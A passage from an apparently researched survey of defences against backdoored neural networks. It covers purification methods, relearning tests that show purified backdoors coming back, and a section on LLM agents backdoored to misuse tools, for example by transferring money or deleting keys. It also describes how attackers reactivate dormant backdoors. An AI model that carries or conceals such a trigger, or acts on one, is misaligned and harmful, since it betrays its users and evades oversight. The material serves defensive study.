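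### When the weights and the data are both suspect

If the checkpoint and the dataset come from different attackers with different triggers, the example has two links. The checkpoint's link only weakens, because the dataset doesn't contain its trigger, and the dataset's link only strengthens. Their strengths are 0.86 and 0.13 at *t* = 3, 0.37 and 0.43 at *t* = 20, and 0.05 and 0.50 at *t* = 60. No amount of training on that dataset makes both small. If the two attackers share a trigger, there is only one link, and it never falls below 0.50.

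The defender can resolve this by separating the trusted data from the suspect data, but not by changing the learning rate or the number of epochs. Suppose the defender first trains on some trusted examples to *t* = 60, which reduces the checkpoint's link to 0.05, and then trains on the suspect data but stops at *t* = 3, which leaves a final link of 0.17. The first stage follows the aggressive advice and the second follows the restrained advice, each for the threat it fits. The plan fails when *e* is zero, because the trusted stage then removes nothing.

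Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Transfer Learning*, ran the most complete experiments on poisoned weights and poisoned data together. They used ResNet-18 image encoders and poisoned the encoder alone, the user's dataset alone, both with the same trigger, or both with different triggers. In the poisoned datasets, 20% of the target class carried the trigger. Their undefended user has little computing power, so trains only a new three-layer head on the frozen encoder.

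Two independent backdoors could coexist. In one test, a BadEncoder model was adapted to SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. When the SVHN data were clean, the encoder's backdoor had an attack success rate of 99.0%. When the data contained a different backdoor, both worked in the resulting classifier, with success rates of 89.0% and 93.9%.

Some encoder backdoors that were weak by themselves became strong when the dataset contained the same trigger. For example, SSLBackdoor's attack success rate (ASR) was 36.5% with clean data and at least 87% with poisoned data. That doesn't prove that the poisoned encoder and the poisoned dataset reinforce each other, because adding a simple patch to the dataset gave an ASR of 92.9% on the same images with a clean encoder.

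The training losses were more informative about restraint. With a clean encoder, the head learned images with the BadNets patch about as fast as clean images, and images with the Blended trigger more slowly. With a poisoned encoder and the same trigger in the data, it learned the poisoned images faster than the clean ones in the first few epochs. So a poisoned checkpoint can reverse the order of learning that moderate fitting relies on, and stopping early would then favour the backdoor.

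Their defence, T-Core, doesn't need trusted data in advance. It builds a trusted set from the suspect dataset in several steps:

1. Select about 1% of each class as seed examples, choosing images that stay in the main cluster of their class, with the same neighbours, across several layers of the network.
2. Expand the seed set by training the head to get the seed images wrong while it learns the rest. Images that then have the highest loss tend to be clean, so they join the trusted set.
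3. Use the trusted set to identify the encoder channels that matter for the real task, and reset the others, about 10%, to random weights.
4. Train a new head and the reset channels on the trusted set, gradually admit more images that the model finds easy, and stop at 90% of the dataset.

The third step changes part of the weights aggressively, while the fourth is restrained in which examples the model sees, rather than in the learning rate or the number of epochs. In the SVHN test, T-Core cut the two ASRs to 9.2% and 2.6% and raised clean accuracy from 67.5% to 86.0%, helped by the channels it retrained. The reported ASRs for the other combinations are below 10%.

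T-Core was sensitive to when it stopped admitting images. Against Blended on CIFAR-10, stopping at 90% of the data let in 13 poisoned images and left an ASR of 5.9%, while stopping at 95% let in 88 and left an ASR of 79.4%. Accuracy fell by less than one point, so a defender would have seen little warning. An attacker who knew how T-Core chooses its seed examples could also restore the ASR to 92.5% with a strong enough trigger. Small datasets were a problem too. On STL-10, which has 5,000 training images, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 55.2% in one test where only the encoder was poisoned.

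These experiments don't compare aggressive and restrained fine-tuning of a whole model, because the undefended baseline trains only the head. The researchers did apply FT-SAM to the head of a classifier trained on poisoned traffic signs. Using clean data equal to 10% of the original set, it lowered accuracy from 81.8% to 21.9% and still left an attack success rate of 20.6%. That result is weak evidence about FT-SAM on a whole network, where it did much better. No published experiment appears to run both kinds of fine-tuning on all four combinations of weights and data.

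Souly and colleagues provide some indirect support for training on trusted data before suspect data. They varied the position of the poisoned examples in fine-tuning, but their model started clean, so their results bear only on the later stage of this plan. When the poisoned examples came after a long run of harmless ones, 100 were enough to plant the backdoor but 20 were not. The researchers report that 20 were enough at the start of training, although they also describe poisoning at the start as mostly ineffective in a related comparison. Shortening the harmless run from 10,000 examples to 1,000 reduced the number of poisoned examples needed at the end. Clean training therefore seemed to make the model harder to poison later, an effect they call path dependence and don't claim to explain. In the worked example, clean training of a clean model has no such effect.

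The benefit may be limited to small numbers of poisoned examples. In Pythia, the backdoor worked after four fully poisoned batches whether the model had first seen 35,000 or 142,000 batches of clean text. But those four batches contained about 4,000 poisoned texts, far more than the 20 to 100 in the fine-tuning tests.

A low learning rate during the suspect stage also helped. Poisoned examples at the end of fine-tuning were much less effective when the rate fell steadily to zero than when it stayed constant. A defender could use such a schedule and put the suspect data last, although the model would also learn less from the legitimate examples in that data.

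In the worked example, the reverse order does even better. Training on the suspect data to *t* = 3 and then on trusted data to *t* = 60 leaves a link of 0.04. This fits the finding that long harmless training after the poisoning brought the ASR close to zero. But the trusted stage may also wear away useful knowledge from the suspect data, which the example doesn't track. If the trusted data were large and varied enough to remove the link without losing that knowledge, the defender would have little reason to use the suspect data.

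The 0.17 figure for the original order also assumes that a purified model learns a backdoor as slowly as one that never had it. Sha and colleagues found that a purified classifier relearned its old backdoor in fewer epochs than a clean one needed to learn it. If the suspect data contain the checkpoint's original trigger, the link after the suspect stage could be well above 0.17.

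## Whether the backdoor is erased or only hidden

The worked example measures a backdoor by a single number, so a purified model whose link is near zero looks the same as one that never had a backdoor. Real networks have millions of weights, so two of them can have the same low ASR for different reasons. Purification may have removed what the attacker taught the model, or it may have left most of that in the weights and made only a small change that stops it from affecting the answer. In the second case, another small change could bring the backdoor back.

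### The relearning test

To test whether a backdoor is erased or only hidden, researchers train the purified model on data that contain a few poisoned examples and measure how fast the attack success rate rises. They also train a control model, which never had the backdoor, on the same data. If the purified model learns the trigger much faster than the control, it has probably kept part of the backdoor. Researchers can use this test to evaluate a purification method because they know the trigger, but a defender who doesn't know it can't run the test on a suspect checkpoint.

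Sha and colleagues provided early evidence in 2022. After super-fine-tuning had cut the ASR of a BadNets backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier to 7.3%, they retrained the purified model on data with 10% of the images poisoned. The ASR rose to 93.5% within two epochs, whereas a clean model needed seven to reach a similar level.

The gap was wider with 1% of the images poisoned. The clean model took 15 epochs to reach an ASR of 81.9%, while models purified by various defences passed that level in three to six. With 0.1% of the images poisoned, the model purified by super-fine-tuning had an ASR of 2.3% after three epochs, compared with 76.3% for Anti-Backdoor Learning.

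### Purified models that relapsed

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, made the test stricter by using so few poisoned images that a clean model hardly learns the trigger. On CIFAR-10, they trained each model for five epochs on 1,000 images, of which one to ten were poisoned, depending on the attack.

They tested five purification methods: their own Feature Shift Tuning (FST); FT-SAM; the pruning method ANP; I-BAU, which trains the model against artificially disturbed inputs; and BTI, which reconstructs a possible trigger and uses it for retraining. For comparison, they fine-tuned some models on correctly labeled images containing the attacker's real trigger. A defender couldn't do this "exact purification" without the trigger, but it shows how a model behaves after more thorough removal.

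The table shows the ASR, in per cent, for ResNet-18 models that the attacker trained with 5% of the data poisoned. The first column of figures is the average over the four attacks before relearning, and the other columns are the results after relearning.

| Model | Average before | BadNets after | Blended after | SSBA after | LC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never had a backdoor | 0.7 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
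| Exact purification | 1.3 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| ANP | 1.5 | 100 | 54.9 | 82.7 | 97.9 |
| I-BAU | 2.9 | 100 | 100 | 94.0 | 99.3 |
| FT-SAM | 3.0 | 100 | 78.9 | 72.2 | 97.9 |
| FST | 0.7 | 100 | 99.9 | 85.5 | 90.4 |
| BTI | 1.5 | 100 | 99.8 | 68.6 | 100 |

Before relearning, the FST models had the same average attack success rate (ASR) as the clean model. After relearning on 1,000 images, only one of them poisoned, the Blended backdoor's ASR was 99.9% in the FST model and 8.1% in the clean model. Clean accuracy changed by less than two points in every purified model.

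Most backdoors also returned in deeper networks, on other datasets and at other poisoning rates. But the LC backdoor recovered only to 12.2% in a DenseNet-161 purified with FT-SAM, and a Blended backdoor planted at a 1% poisoning rate stayed at 0.8% in a ResNet-18 pruned with ANP.

The clean model in the table had not been purified, so the results don't show whether purification itself makes a network easier to poison. A remaining backdoor is still the more likely explanation, given the size of the gap and the resistance of the exactly purified models.

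FST, the more drastic treatment, did not give more lasting protection than FT-SAM. After relearning, its average ASR was about 7 to 25 points higher in all four CIFAR-10 settings with results for both methods on all four attacks. With pretrained networks on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, FST's average was 6 and 10 points lower than FT-SAM's, but still above 75%. The study did not include super-fine-tuning or gentle fine-tuning. Gentle fine-tuning often leaves the backdoor working, in which case there is no relapse to measure.

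### The path back to the attacker's weights

Min and colleagues explain the relapses by how close the purified models remain to the backdoored one. They mixed the weights of the two models in different proportions and measured the ASR of each mixture:

*w*(*t*) = (1 − *t*)*w*₀ + *tw*₁

The weights of the backdoored model, *w*₀, and the purified model, *w*₁, are mixed, with *t* as the purified model's share. For ordinary purification methods, the attack success rate rose back above 20% once *t* fell below 0.5. For exact purification, it stayed at about 2% or less until *t* fell below 0.2. Clean accuracy hardly changed at any value of *t*.

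The researchers conclude that ordinary purification stops too early. Training settles at a point where the trigger no longer works, but a few poisoned images are enough to move the model the short distance back to where it does.

In this test, *t* is a fraction of the distance between two models, whatever that distance is. A method can therefore change the weights a great deal and still leave the model exposed if most of the change doesn't affect the backdoor. This may be why FST relapsed despite starting from a new head.

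### Path-Aware Minimization

Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), tries to push the model further from the backdoor along this path. The defender needs the downloaded weights, some clean images and a set of images carrying a trigger that BTI has reconstructed, all with correct labels. At each step, the defender makes a temporary copy of the current weights *w*, moves it a distance *ρ* back toward the downloaded weights *w*₀, and computes the gradient there:

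*w̃* = *w* + *ρ*(*w*₀ − *w*) / ‖*w*₀ − *w*‖

*w* ← *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w̃*)

The backdoor is stronger in the copy than in the current model, so the gradient keeps correcting the current model after it has stopped responding to the trigger. FT-SAM also computes its gradient at disturbed weights, but chooses the disturbance that most raises the loss rather than one that leads back to the attacker's model. That difference mattered. When the researchers combined FT-SAM with BTI's reconstructed triggers, all four backdoors had an ASR of at least 92% after relearning.

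PAM did much better. The table gives averages over the attacks, in per cent, for backdoors planted at a 5% poisoning rate:

| Data and network | Clean accuracy before PAM | Clean accuracy after PAM | ASR after PAM | ASR after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.6 | 92.7 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 94.1 | 92.4 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 89.6 | 87.8 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
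| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 78.8 | 75.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 73.1 | 68.2 | 1.6 | 7.5 |

The protection lowered accuracy by about two points on CIFAR-10 and almost five on Tiny-ImageNet. It was also weaker against SSBA, whose attack success rate after relearning was 14.2% in ResNet-50 and 14.3% on Tiny-ImageNet.

The step size *ρ* controls the trade-off between resistance to relearning and accuracy. For a Blended backdoor on CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 cut the ASR after relearning from 33.3% to 0.3% and lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 92.0%. The researchers used 0.5 for Blended and SSBA and 0.9 for BadNets and LC in their main CIFAR-10 experiments, but a defender doesn't know which attack to expect. They suggest choosing *ρ* so that clean accuracy stays above a threshold such as 92%. A defender can do this without the trigger, but can't tell from clean accuracy how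 much protection was gained.

PAM also depends on the quality of the reconstructed trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested it on a vision transformer. PAM was reliable against BadNets, WaNet and an attack that uses a different trigger for each image, but not against Refool, SIG or Narcissus. With BI-BAU, the paper's own method, the average ASR was 12.48% after attempts to reactivate the backdoors, close to the result for an idealised form of unlearning.

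### What remains in the activations

Researchers can also look for a dormant backdoor without retraining the model. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, compared the internal activations of purified, backdoored and clean models. They first identified the neurons in the backdoored model that respond most to the trigger. For each layer, they then measured how similar the activations of those neurons are in two models when both receive triggered images. Their backdoor existence coefficient is the average over *N* layers of

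(*S*<sub>D,A</sub> − *S*<sub>C,A</sub>) / (*S*<sub>A,A</sub> − *S*<sub>C,A</sub>)

*S*<sub>D,A</sub> is the purified model's similarity to the backdoored model, *S*<sub>C,A</sub> is the clean model's similarity to the backdoored model, and *S*<sub>A,A</sub> is the backdoored model's similarity to itself, which is 1. The backdoored model therefore scores 1 and the clean model 0. If the similarities in one layer were 0.8 for the purified model and 0.4 for the clean one, the purified model would score 0.67 in that layer.

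The coefficients remained well above zero in purified models whose ASR was close to zero. FST had a high coefficient, while FT-SAM and I-BAU had relatively low ones. The researchers suggest that FST mainly interrupts the backdoor's activations by reinitialising layers, whereas the other two methods resemble training against attacks on the input.

Some of the same researchers invented FT-SAM, which is a reason for caution about that ranking. But the group that invented FST found that FST models relapsed. FT-SAM and I-BAU models relapsed too, so the two measurements don't fully agree, and a lower coefficient doesn't mean that a method has removed enough of the backdoor to prevent relearning.

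### A second backdoor in tool-using agents

Language model agents give researchers another way to tell a hidden backdoor from an erased one, because recognising the trigger and carrying out the attacker's action can be separate steps. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that made Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, misuse its tools. The trigger might be the user's location, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request or a formal style. The actions included transferring money, changing a password and deleting a folder of access keys.

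They tested the strategy that Bouger and colleagues also propose, in which the defender plants a second backdoor and then unlearns it, hoping to remove the original as well. They ran 115 experiments in which the two backdoors had different triggers and actions. The second backdoor failed to take hold in 15 of them.

In the other 100, planting the second backdoor had these effects on the first, before any unlearning:

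| Outcome | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted (the model still recognised the old trigger, but no longer carried out the old action) | 19 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
| Persisted | 15 |

In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action at least half the time. This happened more often when both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages. The original action never persisted when the types matched, but a defender who doesn't know the old trigger's type can't deliberately choose a new trigger to match it.

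Unlearning the second backdoor removed most of what was left of the original. The original backdoor's ASR fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the researchers trained the model to complete the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when they trained it to announce the trigger and refuse the harmful action. These runs over-represented cases in which the original had not persisted, so the rates may be somewhat inflated.

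A low attack success rate in these agents did not always mean that the model had stopped recognizing a trigger. The researchers had trained the models to produce a phrase such as "Trigger subnet detected!" before each backdoor's harmful action, so they could measure recognition separately. After the refusal training, the models they checked still produced the phrase for the defender's trigger every time but no longer carried out its action.

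One test for traces of the original trigger used J-lens, a method that estimates which words a layer's activations are pushing the model toward. One model had transferred money whenever the user connected from a certain range of addresses. After the defender planted and unlearned another backdoor, the model behaved normally on those addresses, but words related to the original trigger were still among the ten that some middle layers promoted most strongly.

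These traces are weak evidence of a dormant backdoor. They come from one illustrated case, and before treatment the same model also promoted trigger-related words on harmless addresses, until the last layer. Finding such words after treatment therefore doesn't show that the model still distinguishes the attacker's addresses from others. Huang and colleagues did not report a relearning test, which would show whether the traces make the backdoor easier to restore.

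Backdoors with the same initial ASR also differed in durability. The researchers replanted five that had survived well, using examples written by a different language model. Both versions had an ASR of 100% at first, but planting the second backdoor erased four of the five new versions. With up to four backdoors in the same model, the share that this step erased fell to about 36%. Unlearning one known backdoor then removed 52 of 60 others.

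All these results come from one model and one set of simulated tasks. The approach can fail elsewhere, as it did for Xu and colleagues with a poisoned retriever.

### An attacker who can retrain the model

One objection to the relearning test is that anyone who can train the purified model on poisoned examples could plant a new backdoor anyway. Sha and colleagues assume such an attacker, who has access to the weights and repeats the original attack. Against this attacker, it makes little practical difference whether a backdoor returns in two epochs or seven.

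The objection is weaker when the attacker controls only a little of the later training data. Users often keep training a model after cleaning it, and outside data may contain a few poisoned examples. In Min and colleagues' tests, adding one to ten poisoned images to a set of 1,000 restored most backdoors but barely implanted them in a clean model. An attacker who supplied the checkpoint would therefore need to control far less of the later data than someone starting from a clean model.

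Attackers may be able to reactivate a backdoor without changing the weights. Both 2024 studies found that small changes to triggered images could make purified models give the attacker's answer again. But Zhu, Liang and Wu's method also fooled models that never had a backdoor, with an average success rate of 61.7%, compared with 79.3% for purified models. Much of its success must therefore come from image classifiers' general vulnerability to small changes in their input.

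Min and colleagues noticed the same problem and penalised alterations that also fooled an exactly purified model. On CIFAR-10, their version raised the ASR of purified models by an average of 66 points but had little effect on clean models, which is better evidence that the original backdoor was still there. The attack was less effective on models purified by an unfamiliar method, with an average ASR of 32.1%.
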